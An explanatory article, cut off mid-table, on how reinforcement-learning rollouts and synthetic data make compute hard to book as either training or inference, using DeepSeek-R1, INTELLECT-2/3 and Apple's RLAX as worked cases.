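# How reinforcement-learning rollouts and synthetic data blur the line between training and inference compute

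## Training, inference and the two budgets they are booked to

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, buy computation for training, which makes or improves a model, and for inference, which runs the model to produce text. The two are usually treated as separate budgets, with training counted as investment in better models and inference as the running cost of serving customers. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in 2024. Since then, a large part of training has consisted of models writing text, which is the same operation on the chip as answering a customer.

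### Tokens, parameters and the arithmetic

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how likely each possible next token is. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training is all training after that, including reinforcement learning. Inference, or generation, means running a finished or partly trained model to produce text, whatever the text is for.

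Computation is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, derives the standard rules for estimating it. Passing a token forward through the model requires one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token, whether it is reading the token or writing it. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate result. Each of those two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token in total.

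The word "active" matters because many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). It therefore needs about 74 billion FLOP to generate a token and about 222 billion to train on one.

Both rules leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. For GPT-3 and its contemporaries, attention was typically under 10% of the total compute. Kaplan and colleagues worked mostly with passages of 1,024 tokens, and by their formula the omitted term is small only when the passage is shorter than about twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens on one problem, so 2N somewhat underestimates their compute.

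### Why generation leaves chips idle

During pre-training, or when a model reads a customer's prompt, the text already exists, so a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once. When the model writes, it has to generate one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) identifies this as the underlying problem with inference, because companies use the same types of chip for training and inference, and those chips are poorly suited to generation. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, and it does only a little arithmetic with them.

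Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts:

time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the speed at which the chip reads its memory, b the number of requests it handles together, and C its arithmetic speed. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

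Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory and performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes. When the chip generates one token for a single request, reading the parameters takes about 4.2 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.014 milliseconds. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves, is then about a third of one percent.

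Batching solves this by using one fetch of the weights to serve many requests. In this example, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetch when the batch reaches about 300 requests.

Batching has limits, though. The model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, in what engineers call the key-value cache, and must re-read them at each step. *PackKV* (2025) puts this cache at 50 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model with a context of 100,000 tokens, compared with 14 for the weights. Together they take up 64 of the 80 gigabytes on an H100, so a batch of 300 such conversations would not fit. Requests share the weights, but each needs its own cache, which is why *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention during generation as limited by memory at any batch size. In models like DeepSeek-V3, different requests also use different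 parameters, so a large batch may force the chips to load nearly all 671 billion even though each token uses only 37 billion.

According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026), chips use only a single-digit percentage of their arithmetic capacity during generation. Buyers who need the memory also have to pay for the idle arithmetic capacity, because manufacturers sell the two together.

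### FLOP, chip-hours and dollars

When utilisation is low, a FLOP count can be a poor guide to how much chip time an activity takes. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a well-optimised system that served DeepSeek's model on machines with eight H100s each. Each machine read 52,300 tokens a second or wrote 22,300. By the 2N rule, reading and writing a token take the same number of FLOP, yet writing took 2.3 times as much chip time. At 74 billion FLOP a token, utilisation was roughly 24% for reading and 10% for writing, measured against the chips' peak 8-bit speed.

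Spending can also diverge from chip-hours, because chips differ in price and generation does not need the ones with the fastest arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H800. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group nonetheless serves models on very large clusters of H20s. Older chips are also cheaper. For a comparison of chip generations, Erdil assumed hourly rental prices of $2.10 for an H100, $1.50 for an A100 and $0.42 for a V100.

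A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. One job trains a model with 10 billion active parameters on a billion tokens at 40% utilisation. Another uses the same model to generate 400 million tokens, either on H100s at 5% utilisation or on V100s, which take four times as long.

| | Training on 1bn tokens (H100) | Writing 400m tokens (H100) | Writing 400m tokens (V100) |
|---|---|---|---|
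| FLOP | 6 × 10^19 | 0.8 × 10^19 | 0.8 × 10^19 |
| Chip-hours | 42 | 44 | 178 |
| Rent, at Erdil's prices | $88 | $93 | $75 |

Training uses more than seven times as many FLOP as generating the text, but slightly fewer H100-hours. On the old chips, generating the text takes four times as many hours as training and still costs less. Anyone who states training's share of an AI budget therefore has to say which measure they are using.

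### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Pre-training uses existing text, while in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training material. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, Lambert explains the relevant form, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 should give 77 as its final answer. A short script extracts that answer and awards 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. For programming tasks, the script runs the model's code against a set of tests.

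Training then runs in a loop. The model attempts each task in a batch several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. The checker scores the rollouts. The trainer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely, copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and starts again with another batch.

Group relative policy optimisation, a common method, compares each attempt with the others at the same task by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the group, though the company has still paid to generate it. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour,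 Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out another recurring expense: because the model changes with every update, the trainer has to keep generating fresh rollouts instead of reusing a fixed stock.

Under the 2N and 6N rules, a token takes 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on, so generation makes up an estimated quarter of the FLOP if the trainer uses each rollout for exactly one weight update. But generation takes a much larger share of the time, from about half to more than nine-tenths in the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues report. This is partly because utilisation is low, and partly because in the simplest set-up every machine waits for the longest rollout in the batch to finish.

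The same software often generates both rollouts and answers to customers, but the two workloads differ in ways that affect cost. A serving system has to answer requests quickly as they arrive. A training system has the whole batch of tasks at the start, so it can reorder them or spread them across machines, and a single slow rollout is acceptable as long as the batch finishes. But training also requires the probability the model gave to each token, and small numerical differences between the generating software and the training software can distort the update. A dollar spent on serving may therefore buy a different number of tokens than a dollar spent on rollouts, even on the same chips.

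For years this kind of training played a minor role. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine intelligence to a cake on which reinforcement learning was the cherry. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model whose results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first successful deployments of the method, and says the whole industry made it a priority soon afterwards.

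### Training for capability, inference for service

The habit of measuring progress by training alone is older than reasoning models. In an influential 2018 analysis, OpenAI judged that the computation used to train a single model was the figure most likely to track how powerful the best models are, ahead of the speed of individual chips or the size of data centres. Two years later, Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error fell as a power of training computation, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the computation therefore cut the error by about 11%, provided that model size and data grew to match. That relation did not include inference, which happened after training, when customers used the model. Ma and Patterson still make this division in 2026, writing that training brings the breakthroughs and the cost of inference decides whether the business is viable.

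The convention counts capability spending (money for computation that improves the best models) as training, and deployment spending (money for running models for customers) as inference.

This approximation was reasonable while pre-training dominated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computation in AI, estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training computation when European lawmakers were drafting the EU AI Act. Pre-training on text written by people involves almost no generation. Any generation in post-training had to fit within the remaining 1 to 10%, so an analyst who misclassified all of it would still have had the training total about right. The total was also convenient because a company roughly settles it before a run begins, an auditor can check it afterwards, and it can be compared between companies.

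Even then, the convention was imprecise, because the final training run (the pre-training and post-training that produce a released model) is only part of a company's R&D compute, which also includes experiments that never lead to a product. But these experiments are clearly development work and easy to distinguish from serving customers.

Rollouts are harder to classify because producing them is inference, but their purpose is training. They have grown fast, and Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training initially grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. Developers also have models write text for other models to learn from (synthetic data), or train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one (distillation). In these cases, the generating model may be a finished product that also serves customers, and it may belong to a different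 company from the one doing the training.

Suppose a company discloses that 60% of its chips run inference. Under the old convention, an outsider could conclude that at most 40% of its computation was improving its models. Now some of that 60% may be producing rollouts or synthetic data, so the outsider can't conclude this unless the company also says what the generated text was for. Estimates of how much of AI spending advances the frontier depend on this kind of reasoning, as do forecasts that treat computation for research and computation for customers as separate quantities. How much of the text that AI companies generate with their models goes into making better models, and where do companies, lawmakers and forecasters draw the line between the two budgets?

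## DeepSeek-R1: where the compute goes in a reinforcement-learning run

Most developers of leading AI models have disclosed little about how they train them to reason. The main exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, and lists the chip-hours in a supplement. Readers can use those figures to estimate how much of the training consisted of generating text.

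### What DeepSeek ran

Both models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 37 billion active parameters that DeepSeek had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. To make R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning to the base model without first training it on worked examples. The checkable tasks came from fields such as mathematics, programming and logic.

In each round, the model attempted 512 questions 16 times each, which produced 8,192 rollouts. The trainer split these at random into 16 batches and made one weight update from each batch, so it used every rollout once. DeepSeek counts each update as a step, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. That works out to 650 rounds and about 5.3 million rollouts.

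DeepSeek capped each response at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and at 65,536 after that. Responses grew longer throughout the run, and both their length and their accuracy jumped when the cap rose. Over the run, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in several further stages. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones and had another of its models tidy them up. The company trained the base model on these examples and then ran reinforcement learning again. The resulting model wrote several answers to each problem in a much larger set, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples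 of writing, translation and other tasks, trained the base model on all 800,000, and finished with another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

The supplement prices all of this at $2 per hour on Nvidia's H800 chip:

| | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

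According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, this was the first public figure for R1's training cost, and it excludes the about $6 million spent on the base model. The figure also excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

Some of this money went into making the model pleasant to use. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and four points lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, though it was much better at competitive programming. Its largest gain was on AlpacaEval, from 24.7% to 87.6%. That test measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. Guo and colleagues describe the motive for the first set of examples as "primarily product-driven". Counting all training as spending on capability therefore includes this work too.

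### The estimate of one-fifth

Before DeepSeek published these figures, outsiders had to estimate them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, written soon after the model's release in January 2025, estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training the base model. Epoch AI later repeated the ratio, reported that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps, and called the gains from such a small amount of compute "transformative".

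The estimate assumed 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts per question and 4,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of about 2 trillion tokens. The numbers of questions and attempts came from an earlier DeepSeek paper, because the first version of the R1 paper didn't give them. Epoch AI called this the biggest uncertainty in the calculation.

The published numbers are 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or 512 rollouts per step, which is 128 times fewer. At 4,000 tokens per rollout, the full 10,400 steps total about 21 billion tokens. The true average was probably higher, since responses were longest in the last part of the run, and an average of 8,000 would give 43 billion. At 8N FLOP per token (2N to generate it and 6N to train on it), the run needed roughly 0.6 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2 to 0.4% of pre-training.

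The chip-hours also rule out the original estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* gives the H800's peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. If R1-Zero's chips had run at that speed for all 101,000 hours, they would have done 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well short of the estimate. Running everything at 8-bit precision would double that maximum, but the chips would still have needed about 85% utilisation to reach the estimate.

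Reinforcement learning looks much larger than 0.2 to 0.4% when measured in chip time. Pre-training took about 2.66 million H800-hours, and R1-Zero's 101,000 hours add 3.8% to that. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% and calls it a share of pre-training compute, although it is a ratio of chip-hours.

Low utilisation explains the difference. By the same reconstruction, R1-Zero's chips averaged about 2 to 4% of their 16-bit peak, counting generation, updates and waiting together. Epoch AI had assumed that reinforcement learning would use the chips about as well as pre-training did, at around 23% of their 8-bit peak. It thought utilisation low enough to make reinforcement learning as expensive as pre-training was unrealistic. Epoch AI overestimated the FLOP by a factor of 50 to 100, but because it also overestimated utilisation,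 its cost estimate of about $1 million for this phase was only five times too high.

### Generation's share in FLOP and in time

DeepSeek's table doesn't separate the hours spent generating rollouts from the hours spent updating weights. Simple arithmetic gives a first idea of the split. For every token the trainer uses, let f be the fraction of generated tokens that reach the trainer, u the utilisation during generation and v the utilisation during updates. Then:

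generation's share of FLOP = 2 / (2 + 6f)

generation's share of chip time = (2/u) / (2/u + 6f/v)

If the trainer uses every rollout, as in R1-Zero, f is 1. The table below compares this case with one in which the trainer uses one rollout in five. The utilisation figures are illustrative and don't come from DeepSeek.

| | Share of FLOP | Share of time (generation 3%, updates 30%) | Share of time (generation 10%, updates 30%) |
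|---|---|---|---|
| Every rollout used | 25% | 77% | 50% |
| One rollout in five used | 62.5% | 94% | 83% |

A trainer may use only some of the rollouts for several reasons. Khatri and colleagues, for example, drop every group in which all the attempts got the same score. They also stop using questions that the model already answers reliably.

The 25% estimate is probably too low for DeepSeek's own models. Their attention takes as much arithmetic as their parameters do at around 5,000 tokens of context, so Epoch AI counted 4N FLOP for each generated token instead of 2N. If updates still take 6N, generation's share rises to 40%.

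DeepSeek's method also includes a step that is neither generation nor a training update. The method penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, and measuring the drift requires running the earlier copy on every rollout, which takes another 2N per token. Under the simple rules, the total is then 10N per token, with 20% for generation, 20% for this step and 60% for updates. DeepSeek's software generates text in a "rollout module" and runs this step in a separate "inference module", so "inference" in an engineer's log may not refer to generating text.

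### Measurements from other runs

Several research groups have timed the stages of reinforcement learning directly, usually because they needed a baseline for a faster system they were building. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for the RhymeRL system, and *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports them for the system of that name. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a single upper figure.

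| | Model size | Length limit (tokens) | Rollouts' share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, mathematics | 32 billion | 16,000 | 91% |
| He and colleagues, code | 32 billion | 16,000 | 84% |
| He and colleagues, longer limit | 32 billion | 32,000 or more | over 95% |
| Gao and colleagues, mathematics | 14 billion | 16,000 | 72% |
| Gao and colleagues, code | 14 billion | 16,000 | 66% |
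| Gao and colleagues, answers judged by a model | 14 billion | 16,000 | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | not stated | 16,000 | up to 70% |

These groups are promoting ways to speed up rollouts, so they have some reason to pick workloads where rollouts are slow. Gholipour and colleagues, who were writing a survey, measured 49% on requests modelled on real use, which have shorter answers, and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

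The first two groups used the same training software, method and length limit, but their mathematics results differ by 19 points. Model size may account for some of the gap, but the responses also differed in length. In He and colleagues' run, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. In Gao and colleagues' runs, three-quarters of responses stayed below about 1,100 tokens and only a few came near the limit. The length limit is therefore a poor guide to how much compute rollouts use unless one also knows how long the responses are.

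The 14-billion-parameter results fit the illustrative calculation quite well. In mathematics, rollouts took about three times as long as updates. If the trainer used each rollout once, rollouts required a third as much arithmetic as updates. The chips would then have worked about a ninth as fast during rollouts as during updates, close to the tenth assumed in the calculation. For He and colleagues' mathematics run, the same reasoning gives a thirtieth or less.

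If the range of 66 to 91% holds for R1, rollouts would have taken between 94,000 and 129,000 of the 142,000 hours spent training R1-Zero and R1. Including the 5,000 hours spent creating data, generation would account for roughly 67 to 91% of the $294,000 cost. This is an extrapolation from much smaller models, so the true figure could lie outside the range.

Classifying all of that as inference would completely change the split between training and inference compute in R1's post-training. But it would reclassify only 3.5 to 5% of the chip-hours that went into the model, because pre-training used far more than post-training.

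### Long attempts and idle chips

Long attempts enlarge the key-value cache, so each chip can handle fewer requests at once. Adding chips does little to finish any one attempt sooner. Long attempts also hold up the other machines whenever the trainer waits for a whole round to finish.

R1-Zero's 650 rounds took 198 hours, or about 18 minutes each. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek served R1 at around 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a rollout that reached the first length limit would take 11 minutes, and one that reached the second would take 22. A few very long rollouts could therefore account for most of a round's duration. The other chips were lightly loaded during that time, since 8,192 rollouts spread over 512 chips is only 16 per chip, even before the short ones finish.

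R1-Zero generated an average of perhaps 60 to 120 tokens per chip per second over the run, including the time spent on updates. The LMSYS serving system for DeepSeek's model, running on similar chips, generated about 2,800. The two workloads aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so wide that the price customers pay per token is a poor guide to what a rollout token costs.

Other groups have measured the waiting directly. Gao et al. found that the longest response in a batch was 25 to 32 times as long as the median. He et al. monitored 64 chips during one step and found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

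### Recovering the lost time

One remedy is asynchronous training, in which some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights. The trainer therefore trains the model on responses from a slightly older version of it. Khatri and colleagues use a variant called PipelineRL, in which the generating chips receive new weights after every update and continue their half-written responses. If the trainer gets eight updates ahead of the generators, it pauses until they catch up. With an 8-billion-parameter model, PipelineRL reached about the same final accuracy as a more conventional asynchronous set-up with less compute, because the chips spent less time idle.

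Partial rollouts reduce the time spent waiting for the slowest attempts. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trainer requests 512 rollouts and stops as soon as 256 have finished. It saves the unfinished ones and resumes them in the next round, where they make up about 40% of the tokens. This raised the number of tokens generated per second by 22.5% on average and by 49.5% in the best case.

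Both methods mix text from different versions of the model, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Gao and colleagues warn that it often lowers accuracy and say many practitioners avoid it for that reason. Zhou and colleagues found accuracy about the same or slightly better, although none of their rollouts spanned more than five versions of the model. Together with the PipelineRL result, this suggests that a delay of a few updates is usually harmless. That may not hold for much longer delays, which neither experiment tested at the scale of R1.

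A numerical mismatch between the generating and training software can do more damage. When Khatri and colleagues ran the model's final layer at higher precision in both programs, the accuracy at which their fitted curve levels off rose from 52% to 61%.

RollPacker saves time without using old weights. It starts 25% more questions than it needs, with 25% more attempts at each, and keeps the first to finish. It sets aside the questions that take too long and runs them together in an occasional long round, so slow attempts mostly delay other slow attempts. With further scheduling improvements, Gao and colleagues trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with the standard software. SortedRL also groups responses by length, and Zhang and colleagues report that the idle share of chip time fell from 74% to under 6%.

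RhymeRL, a system from He and colleagues, also speeds up the writing of responses. A model in training meets the same question many times, and 75 to 95% of the tokens in a response match text from its previous attempt. RhymeRL uses pieces of the old response as a draft, and the model checks several tokens in one pass instead of writing them one by one, so each fetch of the weights supports more arithmetic. The full system ran up to 2.6 times as fast as existing ones.

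These improvements can reduce the share of time spent on rollouts while increasing generation's share of the FLOP. With RollPacker's 14-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, rollouts originally took 66% of the time. Sorting the slow questions into separate rounds made training 1.48 times as fast. If the other stages took as long as before, the rollouts' share of the time fell to about half. But the system started 56% more attempts than it needed in the short rounds and threw some of that text away, so generation's share of the FLOP rose.

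The set-up also affects how compute can be accounted for. DeepSeek's 512 chips alternated between generating responses and updating the model, so a list of machines would not show how much compute went to each job. An asynchronous system runs the two jobs on separate chips, so a company could report them separately, or even count the generating chips as inference.

### Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training

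How much this matters for a company's total compute depends on how large reinforcement learning has become, and few companies have disclosed chip-hours for it. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the reinforcement learning of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* assumes 30% utilisation and converts this to about 10^23 FLOP, which is under 1% of the compute used to pre-train the Llama model that Nemotron Ultra was built on. Epoch AI's later cost estimates assume 5 to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, which would put the share at about 0.06 to 0.25%.

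Microsoft disclosed that the reinforcement-learning run for Phi-4-reasoning took 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem. From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that the run used less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training. But both Microsoft's model and Nvidia's had first been trained on reasoning text generated by other companies' models. Nvidia used text from R1, and Microsoft used text from OpenAI's o3-mini. The small reinforcement-learning shares for both models exclude the compute used to generate that text.

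Most of the evidence about the largest developers compares one model's compute with another's. OpenAI showed a chart in which o3 used ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1, but the presenters didn't say what kind of training compute they meant. Epoch AI argues that it must be reinforcement learning compute, because the chart includes versions with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute that still solved about a quarter of the AIME problems, which a barely pre-trained model could not do. Khatri and colleagues, citing xAI, report a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

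Converting a multiple into a share of compute requires knowing the starting point. Epoch AI guesses that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which it presumes is the base model. A tenfold increase would put o3's reasoning training anywhere below 100% of that pre-training compute. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage but working to raise that to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

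Research on the method already uses more compute than R1 did. A study by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its largest single run took 100,000, about as many as R1-Zero, but on newer GB200 chips and for a model with only 8 billion parameters. For a fixed model and set of problems, they found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases and eventually levels off. Companies that want to keep scaling this stage will therefore need harder problems or stronger base models as well as more chips.

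If a company repeated DeepSeek's recipe with the same pre-training but ten times as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, the reinforcement learning would take 38% as many chip-hours as pre-training. If rollouts again took 66 to 91% of the reinforcement-learning time, they would make up 18 to 25% of the chip-hours in the final training run, compared with 2.4 to 3.3% for R1-Zero.

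## INTELLECT-2: training rollouts on serving hardware

Developers often generate rollouts with the same software that answers customers, so a company might be able to produce them on machines it already runs for customers. In 2025 Prime Intellect, a company that works on decentralised AI training, tried a more extreme version of this idea. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on rollouts from a changing collection of machines that outside contributors ran.

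### Scattered rollouts and central updates

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a model that had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning. A trusted central cluster updated the weights, while contributors' machines only generated rollouts, using vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. These machines could join or leave during the run, and some were much faster than others.

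In each round, the workers generated 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics or programming problems. The trainer made eight weight updates from these 4,096 rollouts. It then sent 62 gigabytes of new weights to the workers through relay servers, splitting the file into pieces so that workers could start downloading before the relays had all of it. Delivery took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second.

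The central cluster trained on rollouts from weights two rounds old, a delay of 16 updates, because it would have sat idle waiting for rollouts from the newest weights. In the main run, delivering the weights took 14 minutes and collecting a checked batch took another 29. The cluster needed about 21 minutes to train on each batch, so two rounds of training covered nearly all of those 43 minutes. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewards rose as fast with delays of up to four steps as with none.

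Unlike a company that uses its own machines, Prime Intellect also had to guard against cheating by contributors, who could save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. Each worker submitted a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, taken every 32 tokens. A validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the results, which was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. Other checks flagged suspicious endings and workers that picked easy problems.

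The model improved only slightly, from 76.6% to 78.8% on AIME 2024 and from 66.1% to 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to QwQ-32B's earlier reinforcement learning. The run is good evidence that scattered serving machines can keep a trainer supplied with rollouts, but weak evidence about how much a model can learn this way.

### The ratio of generation to updates

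Jaghouar and colleagues report that the workers used 4.5 times as many FLOP as the trainer, and elsewhere in the paper give the ratio as about four to one. Generation would then account for 80 to 82% of the total FLOP.

A ratio of 4.5 to one is surprisingly high for a FLOP count. Under the 2N and 6N rules, generation takes only a third as many FLOP as updates if the trainer uses every rollout once. Prime Intellect did discard some rollouts, because its workers kept generating until they had a full batch of problems with both right and wrong answers. But to reach 4.5 to one through discards alone, the trainer would have had to throw away about 93% of the tokens, even though Prime Intellect had already removed problems that were too easy or too hard. It is safer to read the ratio as a comparison of the machines' rated capacity, which would be easier to explain because generation leaves most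 of that capacity unused.

### INTELLECT-3 returns to one cluster

Prime Intellect moved reinforcement learning for its next model from scattered machines to a single cluster of H200 chips (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). Forty-four eight-chip machines generated rollouts and 16 updated weights. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The cluster's network links carry 400 gigabits a second, several hundred times the average speed of INTELLECT-2's weight deliveries.

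The fast network let the trainer send new weights to the workers mid-rollout, as in PipelineRL. The system discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the model. Each step took about 25 minutes, less than half as long as it took without these updates.

The machines generating rollouts still ran as ordinary vLLM servers. Prime Intellect added one command to load new weights and another to restore the original weights between experiments. Serving software therefore needs little modification to generate rollouts, and the harder requirements concern the network and timing.

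### Apple's shared fleet

*RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a related system at Apple that runs on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The trainer regularly copies its weights to a separate server, and inference workers fetch them from there. In the main experiment, workers fetched every sixteenth version, and the trainer accepted rollouts up to 32 versions old. Each step took about 45 seconds, so a worker changed weights roughly every 12 minutes.

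Apple started from the same QwQ-32B model as Prime Intellect and trained it on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. After less than 13 hours on 1,024 TPUs, its accuracy on problems from 2025, with eight attempts at each, had risen by 12.8%. These problems were newer than the model's original training data, so this result is stronger evidence than INTELLECT-2's that a model can learn from rollouts generated many updates earlier.

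RLAX runs on chips that Apple shares between jobs, and higher-priority jobs, such as inference, can take chips from training at any moment. The system saves its weights and its place in the list of problems, typically once per training step, and restarts from there. It doesn't save the key-value caches of unfinished rollouts, so an interruption also loses the text that workers were generating.

When Apple increased the generating cluster from 128 to 1,024 units, the workers produced eight times as many rollouts, but training steps ran only 3.6 times as fast because the trainer could no longer keep up. A serving fleet can therefore add training capacity only while the trainer is short of rollouts.

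That shortage is common. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, ran several experiments with large open models on programming tasks and found that the trainer spent 30 to 74% of its time waiting. In the worst case, 128 chips generated rollouts, and the 128 chips training the model could have used them five times as fast as they arrived. Part of the problem was that the tasks were too easy. The model solved 55% of them on every attempt, and those tasks gave it nothing to learn from. Harder tasks might have helped as much as extra machines.

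### DeepSeek's nights

DeepSeek moves machines between inference and training every day. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a 2025 overview of its serving system, explains that the company uses all its nodes to serve customers during the busiest daytime hours and shifts some of them to research and training at night. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* reports the same practice, but relies on DeepSeek's own figures.

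Over 24 hours in late February 2025, serving used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average, with eight H800s in each. If the whole fleet was 278 nodes, an average of 51 were free for other work, which is about 9,800 H800-hours a day, or 18% of the fleet's time.

At that rate, DeepSeek could accumulate the 101,000 hours it spent on R1-Zero in just over ten days. The 2.66 million hours it spent pre-training the base model would take about nine months. The reserve was large compared with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning at the time, but small compared with its pre-training. However, the rate is based on a single day, and "research and training" could include many things besides rollouts.

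### Slow rollouts and interruptions

Chips that suit customers may be too slow for rollouts. DeepSeek's service generated 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, explain that DeepSeek accepts this low speed to batch many requests together and save chips for internal use. At that speed, a rollout of 32,768 tokens, R1-Zero's first length limit, would take about 26 minutes, whereas R1-Zero's rounds averaged 18 minutes, including the weight updates. If the trainer had to wait for every rollout, DeepSeek would need smaller batches, which generate each answer faster but produce fewer tokens per chip.

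RollPacker's remedy of starting more rollouts than necessary can waste a lot of generated text. In one experiment with a 235-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts they started, and the trainer was still idle 30% of the time.

Rollouts that use tools are harder to interrupt when customers need the chips back. A model that is fixing a program works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that holds its half-edited files. To resume the attempt later, the company has to preserve the sandbox, and a newer version of the model then has to continue from edits it didn't make. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs. Sandboxes can also be a bottleneck that spare serving chips don't relieve. When the group tried to run 960 rollouts at once, it exceeded its account's limits, and some sandboxes took an hour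 to start.

### Keeping the weights fresh

A machine that serves customers can use the same weights for every request, while one that generates rollouts needs new weights throughout the run. The runs described above differ in how much delay they allow and how they divide their hardware:

| | Generation hardware relative to update hardware | Delay allowed |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 4 to 4.5 | 2 rounds (16 updates) |
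| INTELLECT-3 | 2.75 | 8 versions of the model |
| RLAX, main run | 1 | 32 versions |
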